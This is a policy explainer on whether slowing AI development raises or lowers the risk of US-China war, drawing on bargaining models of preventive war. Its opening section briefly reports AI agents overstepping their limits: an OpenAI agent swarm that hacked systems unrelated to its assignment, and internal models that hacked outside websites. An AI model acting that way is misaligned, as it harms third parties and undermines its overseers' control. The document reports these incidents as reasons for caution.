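# Does slowing AI development raise or lower the risk of great-power war?

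## What would slowing AI mean, and why might it affect the risk of war?

In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies called for a slower pace of AI development. A slowdown could affect the risk of war between great powers, but people disagree about how. Some fear that a country which slows its AI work will tempt a rival to attack or coerce it. Others fear that very fast AI progress could frighten a state into attacking before its rival becomes too powerful to challenge. Both arguments are mostly about the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, which also have nuclear weapons pointed at each other.

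On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems unrelated to their assignment. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the model-sharing platform the agents hacked. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

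The slowdown he asked for was milder than the word suggests, because training would continue. Companies would take longer to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

That weekend, Anthropic committed to only one part of Amodei's plan. It promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check the company's safety practices and report incidents. It did not commit to a limit on how fast it develops AI. Amodei also wants AI companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government help because some of that coordination is legally difficult. He wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian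 ones as well, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Financial incentives also discourage slowing down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety concerns would delay his company's sale. States face a similar dilemma, and they have no government above them to enforce a bargain.

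### How Washington and Beijing answered

Before the executives called for a slowdown, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the lead American official in AI talks with China, had already ruled out a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). President Trump rejected the executives' call within days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). He thought the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to geopolitics, arguing that he sees leadership in AI as a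 contest with China and light regulation as the way to stay ahead.

China's position was more open, but also more conditional. Xi Jinping had already said, at the launch of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, that AI must always stay under human control. Shortly before the talks, Chinese state television set out two conditions, which the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, and others read as Beijing's own. Negotiators would have to separate real security threats from ordinary technological rivalry, and the United States would have to show that any rules also bound American companies. The center suggests that Beijing has a self-interested reason to listen, because the Communist Party probably trusts its control over Chinese labs and so has most to fear from an uncontrollable model that an American lab rushes out.

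The United States and China have discussed AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the Chinese account of the preparatory meetings on 21 September, and Xi visited Washington later that week. The summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents, a plan for a dialogue on AI in November, and an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither account mentions a limit on the pace of development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as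 The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported in November.

The White House now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. From here on, this report follows researchers, who use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that matches people at most mental tasks and "superintelligence" only for AI that far surpasses people.

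Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement limits how armies use AI, but not how fast laboratories can improve it. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They did not resolve their dispute over advanced chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects them to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

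On 9 November, six other countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, went further, at least in writing, by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

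The most specific proposal came on 30 November from Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's leaders. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after a developer has shown adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), their suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it.

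### Three kinds of slowdown

People who argue about "a slowdown" often mean different things. In a unilateral slowdown, one state or its companies develop AI more slowly while rivals carry on. In an agreed slowdown, rival states limit the pace or level of AI development together, with or without verification. In an imposed slowdown, one state slows a rival's AI development against its will.

A small unilateral slowdown took place in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models in internal use had hacked outside websites. According to the Center for American Progress, the two companies paused training on their new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely restarted. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model the same month. The US government was also holding back American models. It took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, yet it exempted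 Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from its licensing scheme. Taking the two models off the market delayed sales more than research, but it shows that a government hostile to "pausing" can still slow its own side.

Amodei's coordination among companies in democratic countries would look like an agreement to the firms involved, but the Chinese government would see it as a unilateral slowdown because no Chinese lab would take part.

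The United States and China have not yet agreed to slow AI development. The closest they have come is the Shenzhen understanding, which restricts the use of AI but not its progress. A real example has to come from another technology. From late 1958 to 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban.

An imposed slowdown is already under way, through US controls on the sale of compute, the chips and computing power used to train and run AI. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls again, extending them to data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne reports that the best chip Nvidia, the leading American AI chipmaker, may sell to China under licence is its second-tier H200. American officials defend the controls as a way to keep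 their lead, and Chinese officials call them an attempt to hold back the country's development, so the two sides largely agree on what the controls are meant to do.

### How far apart the two countries are

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind them. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked first among open-weight models on 3 December in an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

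The gap looks much wider in chips. Bessent said on 20 November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own. He was defending the export restrictions, so his estimate is an interested party's guess, but there is little doubt that China is behind in chips.

The estimate of "some months" for the gap is also doubtful, because leading labs keep stronger models than the ones they sell, and nobody outside can compare those. American officials also accuse Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If they are right, China's progress depends partly on America's, so a change in America's pace would also affect China's.

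### Some terms from the study of war

A great-power war is one in which two or more of the strongest military states fight each other directly. Arming one side in someone else's war does not count, nor does espionage. Sabotage is harder to classify, because a cyberattack that ruins a data centre could remain part of a covert dispute or could start a war.

Preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks are easy to confuse because in both the attacker says it had no choice. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike, for example after seeing enemy missiles on the launch pad. It starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later, perhaps based on a forecast of the rival's strength in five years, and would rather fight now. The rival in a preventive war may have no plan to attack.

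The logic of preventive war rests on the idea of a window, a limited period when a state is unusually strong or unusually exposed. A state is tempted to act during a window of opportunity, while it still can, and has reason to fear that another state will act during its window of vulnerability.

In a security dilemma, one state builds up its forces purely to feel safe, but its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive and builds up as well, and both may end up less secure. AI worsens this dilemma because the same model can find a flaw in a computer system for the owner to fix or for an enemy to exploit.

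Nuclear weapons change all of these calculations. A country can be far weaker than its rival in every other respect and still make an attack ruinous for the attacker if it has a secure second-strike force. This consists of nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike and could be used in reply, such as missiles on submarines at sea.

### The two rival claims

The case that slowing AI provokes conflict begins with deterrence. States refrain from attacking when they expect to lose, or to suffer more than they could gain. Suppose that American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not. Within months the American lead in models is gone, and after that Chinese forces may have the better tools for breaking into networks, guiding drones and planning operations. Leaders in Beijing might then see a temporary chance to press a claim, over Taiwan for instance, that they would otherwise have left alone.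 Leaders in Washington, seeing the same danger, might rush to catch up or attack. Bessent reasons along these lines when he calls America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A treaty might not solve the problem, because a state that cheated in secret would gain on one that complied. And if AGI does give its first owner a lead large enough to dictate terms to everyone else, a country that slows down risks losing its independence.

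Some argue that fast shifts in capability provoke conflict because states fear what a stronger rival might do later. Suppose that American labs do not slow down, and that AI which builds better AI turns a lead of some months into one that no rival can close. Chinese leaders would have to consider what the United States might do with such power in two years' time. American leaders could promise restraint, but they could not guarantee that they would keep the promise once they were stronger, a difficulty that scholars call the commitment problem. An attack that looks reckless today might then seem safer than waiting. A slow change leaves a worried state time to build defences, copy the technology, find allies or strike a bargain, while a fast one may leave it only a choice between submission and force. Even a state without ambitions of its own might attack if it believed it would soon be too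 late, and it might be wrong about that because it cannot see inside its rival's laboratories. On this account, the acceleration that alarmed Amodei in the summer of 2026 is a danger to peace even if every AI system does exactly what its makers intend.

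## How can a coming shift in power cause a war that both sides would rather avoid?

A state's fear of a stronger rival does not by itself explain why it would go to war. War harms the winner as well as the loser. If leaders in Washington and Beijing could both foresee roughly how a war between them would end, they could agree on something close to that result today without losing the ships, cities and soldiers. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most theories of war fail because they don't address this. An explanation has to show what kept the two sides from a deal both would have preferred. The absence of a world government to stop states from fighting doesn't show this, and neither does the attacker's belief that it would gain more than it lost. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that widely used textbooks have since replaced the older picture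 of states seeking victory with this view of war as a failure of bargaining.

### The deal that beats a war

Fearon imagines two people who can keep 100 dollars if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each person 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole 100. Fighting is therefore worth 30 dollars to each (half of 100, minus 20). Neither should accept less than that, but any split that gives both more is better than fighting. After each takes 30, the remaining 40 dollars is the bargaining surplus, which is the combined cost of fighting that the two sides save by agreeing and can divide between them.

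The stronger side gets a better deal, but there is still a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. If one person has an 80 percent chance of winning, the fight is worth 60 dollars to that person and nothing to the other, which leaves the same 40 dollars to share. So in this theory, a large gap in power between two countries does not give them a reason to fight.

The result assumes, among other things, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and can divide whatever is in dispute. Some stakes, perhaps including the government of Taiwan, look impossible to divide. Fearon answered that states can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the bargain. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even if the prize is all or nothing, two states could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the destruction. But the loser could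 refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway, which is why states don't settle disputes this way.

That leaves two ways for rational leaders to end up at war. They may misjudge each other because each side hides its strength and bluffs. Or they may see a good deal but be unable to trust it to last. A power shift, meaning a change in how well each side would do if they fought, creates this second problem.

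### Why nobody believes the rising state

The rising state, the one that the shift favours, has strong reason to avoid a war while it is still weak. It would willingly offer its rival, the declining state, a generous long-term share of whatever they are disputing. The commitment problem is that the declining state can count on only the part of the offer that the rising state will still want to honour once it is strong. By then, the declining state will do better to give in to new demands than to fight from a weak position.

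In Fearon's model, the declining state distrusts the rising one even though each side knows exactly what the other wants and they agree about who would win a war now and who would win one later. The rising state need not be unusually greedy or dishonest. Once it is stronger, it will find that it can ask for more and get it. The declining state can't make a binding commitment either. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its rival would gain no leverage from its new strength, and there would be no reason to fight now.

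In Fearon's account, a declining state starts a preventive war because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later attack, as people often assume. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have controlled enough oil to have a great deal of leverage over Americans. *Putin's Preventive War* applies the same logic to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and lists fear of both a later war and later coercion. The political scientist Jack Levy points out that even a limited shift that leaves the rival weaker can reduce the stronger state's bargaining leverage.

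This weakens the common reassurance that no American government would ever invade a country with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could be certain of that and still dread bargaining over Taiwan or trade with an America that had superintelligence.

### How large the shift has to be

Most shifts in power do not cause war, because the rising state can make some concessions immediately. Bargaining breaks down when those concessions are not enough. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) found this breakdown in formal models of coups, secessionist civil wars and wars between states, and expressed the condition for it as a single inequality. He applied that inequality to war in more detail two years later.

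Two states divide a "pie" of size 1 in every period, which for convenience can be a year. The symbols are these:

- δ (delta) is the discount factor, the weight that leaders give to next year compared with this one. At δ = 0.95, a benefit next year counts for 95 percent of the same benefit now.
- B is the value today of all the pies from now on. It equals 1/(1 − δ), so it is 20 when δ is 0.95 and 100 when δ is 0.99.
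- M₁(t) is the least that the rising state can be sure of, from year t onwards, whatever its rival does. In the case of war, it is what the rising state can expect from fighting in year t.
- M₂(t) is the same thing for the declining state.

War follows when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − (M₁(t) + M₂(t))

Bargaining breaks down when the rising state's guaranteed share grows in one year by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is everything there is to divide minus what each side could get by force.

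In year t, the declining state can expect M₂(t) if it fights. If it holds back, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole pie, which is 1. For later years, the rising state can credibly promise at most B − M₁(t+1), because it could get M₁(t+1) by fighting. The best believable offer is therefore 1 + δ(B − M₁(t+1)). If M₂(t) is larger than that, no peaceful bargain can hold. Because 1 + δB equals B, this condition can be rearranged into the inequality above. In Powell's alternative reading, what the declining state can seize today and what the rising state can seize tomorrow add up to more than the whole.

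The formula becomes simpler once war has a definite price. Let p be the rising state's chance of winning and d the share of all present and future pies that a war would destroy. Then M₁ is p(1 − d)B, M₂ is (1 − p)(1 − d)B, and the surplus is dB. For leaders who care about next year almost as much as this one (δ close to 1), war follows when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the jump in the rising state's chance of winning. By fighting now at the better odds, the declining state gains Δ(1 − d), and it attacks if that is more than the war would destroy.

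This implies that a shift in the chance of winning must be at least d/(1 − d) to be dangerous, where d is the share of the value that war destroys. If war destroys 10% of the value, a shift of about 11 percentage points is enough. The minimum rises to 25 points at 20%, 43 at 30%, and 67 at 40%. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 points. For states with nuclear weapons, this is the most comforting result in this literature, provided that an attacker would lose that much.

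But d measures the damage as a share of what is at stake, so the same damage gives a smaller d when the stakes are higher. Fearon makes this point about his own cost terms, which shrink as there is more to win. If leaders came to believe that AI would determine who runs the world, d would be smaller for the same number of ruined cities.

Powell also applies this scheme to pre-emptive attacks. Suppose that striking first raises a side's chance of winning by f and being struck first lowers it by f. A state that decides to wait then lets its rival's chance of winning rise by 2f, and no peaceful division is stable when 2f(1 − d) > d. With d at 0.2, f only has to exceed 0.125. Fearon doubts that such advantages often start wars by themselves. He notes that European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks a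 first-strike advantage mostly makes other quarrels harder to settle, by shrinking the range of deals that both sides would keep.

### Does it matter how fast the shift is?

Powell's summary is that "large, rapid" shifts in power cause war. His inequality compares one period with the next, so a rise spread over ten periods looks about a tenth as dangerous in each. This supports slowing a shift less than it seems to, because the formula doesn't specify how long a period is. If a period is a day, hardly any shift in history was large, but a government that expects to be at its rival's mercy in five years will take little comfort from how small the change is each day.

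The way around this is to let the declining state look further ahead, to some year T. The most it could hope for from peace is the whole pie every year until then, and after that whatever the rising state could not take by force. The same steps as before show that peace cannot last if, for some T,

(1 − d)(δᵀp(T) − p(0)) > d

Here p(0) is the rising state's chance of winning now and p(T) its chance T years from now. The length of the shift matters only through δᵀ, the weight the declining state's leaders give to year T. If they care about the distant future nearly as much as the present, δᵀ stays close to 1 and it hardly matters whether the shift takes one year or five.

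Krainin (2015) reached the same view from a formal condition for preventive war, finding that relatively slow shifts in power can cause such a war if they persist, though it may come only after a delay. This brings the bargaining models closer to the older power transition theory, in which the danger has always come from changes that take decades.

Whether peace can last depends heavily on patience. In this example, the rising state's chance of winning climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, and war would destroy a fifth of the value, so d is 0.2. The table gives the highest value that the left side of the inequality reaches, and peace cannot last if that value is above 0.2.

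| Length of the rise | δ = 0.95 a year | δ = 0.99 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.284 (war) | 0.313 (war) |
| 5 years | 0.157 (peace possible) | 0.285 (war) |
| 10 years | 0.036 (peace possible) | 0.251 (war) |
| 19 years | below 0 (peace possible) | 0.195 (peace possible) |

The rise needs to take only four years if leaders are less patient, compared with 19 if they are patient. For patient leaders, the figure is still slightly above the threshold at 18 years.

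Concessions during a five-year rise can be large enough to keep the declining state from fighting when the discount factor δ is 0.95, but not when it is 0.99. In this example, one pie is everything the two states have to divide in a year. At δ = 0.95, the whole future is worth 20 pies, and the declining state can expect 8 from fighting now. If it keeps the peace, it could get at most 4.5 pies in concessions during the rise and about 4.3 afterwards, for a total of about 8.8. At δ = 0.99, the whole future is worth 100 pies, and fighting now is worth 40. Getting everything for five years is then worth only 4.9 pies. The declining state could get another 26.6 afterwards, but the total of 31.5 is still well below what it can expect from fighting.

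All of these figures make peace look easier to keep than it is, because they assume that the declining state gets every concession its rival could believably make. Fearon assumed nearly the reverse, with the rising state setting the terms each year and offering the declining state just enough that it accepts. If Powell's cost of war is put into Fearon's version, the same rise would have to take 11 years at δ = 0.95 and 53 years at δ = 0.99 to avoid war. The annual pace matters more directly in Fearon's version, because the rising state has to compensate the declining state for each year's loss of power out of what the two are dividing that year.

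So a slower shift is safer under either set of assumptions. But the time needed ranges from four years to half a century, depending on how patient the leaders are and who gets to dictate terms, and nobody can measure either of those well.

### What slowing down buys

If a slowdown merely postpones the same gap in power, its only benefit is the delay. That matters to a leader who discounts the future, but rather little to one who is thinking about where the country will stand in 2050. Amodei spoke of an extra year or two. In the example above, stretching a one-year shift to three years lowers the figure to 0.217 at δ = 0.95, which is still above the threshold. The numbers are invented, so this proves nothing about AI, but it suggests that a short delay would do little to prevent war unless something else changes in the meantime.

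Making the shift smaller works much better. If the rising state's chance of winning stops at 0.75 instead of 0.9, the war condition fails however fast the shift happens and however patient the leaders are. The same is true if war would destroy 0.3 of the value instead of 0.2. The best argument for slowing AI is therefore that the extra time lets the other side catch up or build defences, which makes the final gap smaller. A slowdown would help much less if both sides only waited.

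Waiting also costs money, which these formulas leave out. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war, because a state that must spend heavily every year to deter an attack may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper than paying forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of staying permanently ready against the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider whether to start the war itself. If the AI race slowed but both sides kept arming as fast as they could, they would bear that expense for longer.

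Shifts of this size may not happen at all. Powell admits that his models treat the shift as a "black box", without explaining what causes it, and he suspects that differences in economic growth are too small to cause wars in this way. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, adds that most large, rapid shifts come from decisions to arm, and that a state will be more hesitant to arm if its rival can see it doing so. If AI mainly adds a percentage point or two to growth each year, the resulting shift is probably one that Powell would consider too small. If AI gives one side a way to cripple the other's forces within a couple of years, it looks more like a new weapon, and a shift of 25 points or more is easier to imagine.

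### Bargaining over the shift itself

The models so far leave out an obvious remedy, which is for the rising state to agree to rise less. Fearon mentioned this in passing, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, worked it out. In his model, two states divide both a territory and a stock of resources that determines who would win a war. When they can bargain over both, they never fight, however large or fast the coming shift would have been. A promise not to use future strength is hard to believe, but giving up some of that strength today is more credible because the state no longer has it to use. If a power shift does lead to war, Chadefaux concludes, something must have made bargaining over power impossible or not worthwhile.

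Chadefaux gives examples of states that struck such bargains, or at least behaved as if they had. In the 18th century the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at about two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. When Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria around 1770, the powers restored the balance by giving Austria a piece of Poland. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority, partly so that West Germany could not rearm unnoticed as its economy grew. Chadefaux thinks there were many more cases, because states that quietly hold back leave little evidence. He may be right, but his claim is hard to test because he counts missing evidence in its favour. He also grants that the coal and steel community was meant as a cartel as well.

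An agreed slowdown of AI would be a bargain of this type, except that a company can restart a paused training run, while a navy that scraps a battleship needs years to build another. A pause therefore depends partly on a promise not to restart, and the rising state finds it hard to make such promises believable. Giving up chips or not building data centres comes closer to Chadefaux's transfer of resources.

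He also gives reasons why such bargains fail, and several apply reasonably well to AI. One is that states cannot hand over knowledge or experience. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because knowledge wins wars only in combination with material things. His reply fits AI fairly well, since a lab cannot unlearn how to train a model but needs compute to train a large one. Another reason is that some capabilities, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided. The rising state may then have to concede either too little to satisfy its rival or so much that it becomes the one in danger. AGI would pose the same problem if it arrived as a sudden step. Powell calculates a threshold for concessions of territory that brings military strength. A series of small concessions that each shift the odds of winning slightly does not lead to war, but a single concession that shifts them by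 d/(1 − d) or more can.

States are also reluctant to limit their power when its source makes them rich. Chadefaux doubts that China would cut its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and both China and the United States would lose a great deal of income by giving up AI. In his model, two states bargain over land that is useful in itself and also helps to win wars. War can break out if the declining state values the future more than the rising one does, because the declining state looks ahead and wants a large concession now, which the impatient rising state refuses to make. He guesses that autocracies are more patient than democracies, so the most dangerous pair would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. A runaway American lead in AI would create roughly that pair. But he warns that nobody can observe how patient a state is, so the guess is hard to check.

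A state that weakens itself to calm one rival also weakens itself against every other state, and Chadefaux shows with a simple three-player model that this can make fighting the better choice. The United States and China would each have to consider Russia, among others. Leaders also have to win support for the bargain at home, and their successors may not keep it. Many Japanese officers and right-wing politicians saw the naval limits of 1930 as treason, and an assassin shot the prime minister who had accepted them.

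### What the models leave out

These models mostly treat a country as a single actor weighing gains and losses. Powell drops that assumption in one variant, where a country has two factions and the one in power is more likely to stay there if it fights and wins. That faction may then choose a war that is bad for the country as a whole, because it prefers a large share of a smaller total. This can happen without any change in AI or the rival's growth, and slowing either would not prevent it.

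The historical record is also less tidy than the formulas. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, argues that power shifts have only sometimes led to war, and that declining democracies have chosen accommodation, alliances or their own rearmament over attack. (Fearon's reading of the Kuwait war is hard to square with that.) Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, studied twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argues that military strategy explains which ones led to war. In his account, war is likely if the declining state plans to win by manoeuvre, but the shift passes peacefully if it expects a war of attrition. Twelve cases are not many, but the finding fits the theory, because leaders who expect a long war will expect it to destroy more. Their decision depends on the d they expect, and they can be badly wrong about it.

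Even perfect estimates of the shift in power and the cost of war would not let anyone predict when a war will start. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out in any single case is closer to random. A threshold such as the 0.2 in the example is exact only inside the model. In a real crisis, a slower shift might make war less likely without ruling it out, and a fast shift might not lead to war.

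## What happens if only one side slows down?

In most of the bargaining models, power shifts because the rising state grows or arms, but in a unilateral slowdown the declining state causes its own decline. If only American labs slow down, China becomes the rising state even if its labs work no faster than before.

How soon China would overtake the United States depends on the size of the American lead and on how much American labs slow down. If the lead is six months, a complete American halt would let Chinese labs catch up in six months. If American labs kept working at half the Chinese pace, catching up would take a year, and at three quarters of the Chinese pace it would take two. So the slower pace that Amodei proposed would use up far less of the lead than a halt of the same length. The lead would last longer still if Chinese labs rely on distillation from American models.

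### How a pause could lead to war

A leading country that slows down alone might attack its rival while it still can. For example, American officials might see Chinese models catch up, decide they could not rely on Beijing's promises of restraint, and sabotage or bomb Chinese data centres. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a mild version of this, in which the United States threatens cyberattacks on data centres to keep China from dominating AI. But a government that has chosen to slow down can speed up again, which is much easier than attacking. It would have reason to attack only if it thought a restart would come too late, or if something at home prevented one, such as a law passed after an accident.

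The follower might also exploit its new lead. If Chinese leaders expected to stay ahead, they could demand more over Taiwan or trade, and a war might start if Washington refused. If they expected American labs to resume work and catch up, they would be tempted to act before they lost the lead. The same pause would then have given each side in turn a reason to act early.

The country that paused could also resume development and race to catch up. Its labs, having lost months, would be tempted to drop the safety work they had paused to do, and Chinese leaders would see that they were losing their new position. The race would then be closer and more hurried than before the pause. This is probably the most likely of the three outcomes, since nobody has to decide to fight. It raises the risk of war only indirectly, by making later shifts in power faster and each side more suspicious.

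### Do states act on windows?

Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, argues that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. He attributes nine major wars since 1756 at least partly to these shifts or to false beliefs about them. Besides the danger of an early attack, he also warns that declining states take bigger risks in diplomacy and trust agreements less. Rising states hide their grievances to avoid provoking an attack, so nobody can settle them. Even if the shift passes peacefully, the state that has risen wants privileges to match its new strength, and the other often refuses to give them up.

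Haste may be the most relevant danger for a pause with a fixed end date. In 1755 Britain and France were negotiating a dispute over the Ohio Valley that had grown largely out of false intelligence. French leaders were just discovering this when France hurried troops to North America before the stronger British navy could close the Atlantic. The warships carrying the troops had been stripped of their guns, and Britain took the chance to attack them. Van Evera thinks that with more time the two governments might have uncovered their mistake.

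He also says that a declining state has less reason to fight during such a window if it can find allies or rebuild its strength, or if it has few quarrels with its rival. The United States could rebuild its strength by restarting its labs, but it has a serious quarrel with China over Taiwan.

Van Evera argues that large windows are rare, but that leaders often imagine them and act as if they were real. In the late 1970s, for example, American strategists feared that new Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all of America's land-based missiles in their silos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) describes how Western analysts turned this American "window of vulnerability" into a Soviet window of opportunity that would last through much of the 1980s. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, supported the idea, and the forecast was for five to seven dangerous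 years. Yet the article pointed out that nobody could cite a Soviet authority who shared this view.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, later concluded in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missiles and that the window had never existed. According to Podvig, fear of it was still largely responsible for the American military build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s and the accompanying rise in tension. Since there was no window, the absence of a Soviet attack is weak evidence of how states treat real ones. The episode is better evidence that a country can start racing to close a gap that doesn't exist.

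In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow doubted that a military advantage is enough to make states attack. He dealt mainly with states that had such an advantage, and less with states that feared decline. His comparison therefore counts more against the worry that China would exploit an American pause than against the worry that a country about to be overtaken would attack. Lebow has since argued that leaders use force out of need more often than out of opportunity. Egypt's leaders attacked Israel in 1973 although they knew their forces were weaker, because they thought doing nothing would be worse.

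In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow examines a data set of wars since 1648 and finds that rising and dominant powers rarely fought mainly for security or material gain and far more often fought for standing. He sees no support for rationalist theories of war. Van Evera found preventive motives in most of the wars he surveyed, but part of the difference is that he counts any motive that contributed to a war, while Lebow looks for the main one. If Lebow is right, a gap of several months in AI would be a weak reason to fight, unless leaders came to treat first place in AI as a matter of national standing, as some already describe it.

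### The case for keeping the lead

In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch argue against an American pause, in reply to the open letter that asked labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. They first distinguish two kinds of race. In a definite race, such as a marathon, only the order at the finish matters. An indefinite race has no finish, so a competitor has to stay ahead all the time, as Britain tried to do when it and Germany were building battleships before the First World War. They consider AI an indefinite race.

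Prasad and Welch give an economic reason and a military one for the United States to stay ahead in AI. AI that transforms the economy would make its owner's output grow faster, and in the Second World War the Allies' larger industrial base eventually overwhelmed better German and Japanese forces. The military reason is that Chinese leaders might decide to move against Taiwan if they saw that they had caught up with the United States but did not expect this to last. Prasad and Welch call this feeling of now or never "temporal claustrophobia," a phrase from the historian Nick Mulder. They would accept a pause only if the existential dangers of AI became overwhelming.

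The two reasons work on very different timescales. Faster growth takes years to turn into ships and missiles, so it can't explain why a six-month pause would make an invasion of Taiwan feasible. A pause that short could have that effect only if the new models were useful in war almost at once, for example for breaking into military networks. This was implausible when the letter appeared, but it is more plausible now that AI agents can carry out serious cyberattacks. Even so, a competitor that falls behind in an indefinite race can by definition catch up, so a short pause is less harmful than the argument implies.

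Mulder's own examples also suggest that a growing American lead could raise the risk of war. He says that some Chinese Nationalist leaders preferred to fight Japan in 1937 because they expected it to grow stronger every year. Chinese leaders who watched the American lead in AI widen every year would be in the same position. A steady lead may deter them, as Prasad and Welch hope, but a rapidly growing one could produce the claustrophobia that Prasad and Welch want to prevent.

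Others think AI is a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner complete dominance over countries without it. If he is right, even a brief lag could leave a country permanently behind, and the leader would take an enormous risk by pausing. The same year, a US congressional commission recommended a government programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb.

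### The reply: winning the race is also a threat

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions behind this case, which are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care most about survival. But then China and Russia would have to regard an American project as a threat to their survival, since it could make their nuclear deterrents useless. They might attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded, hoping to keep the war limited.

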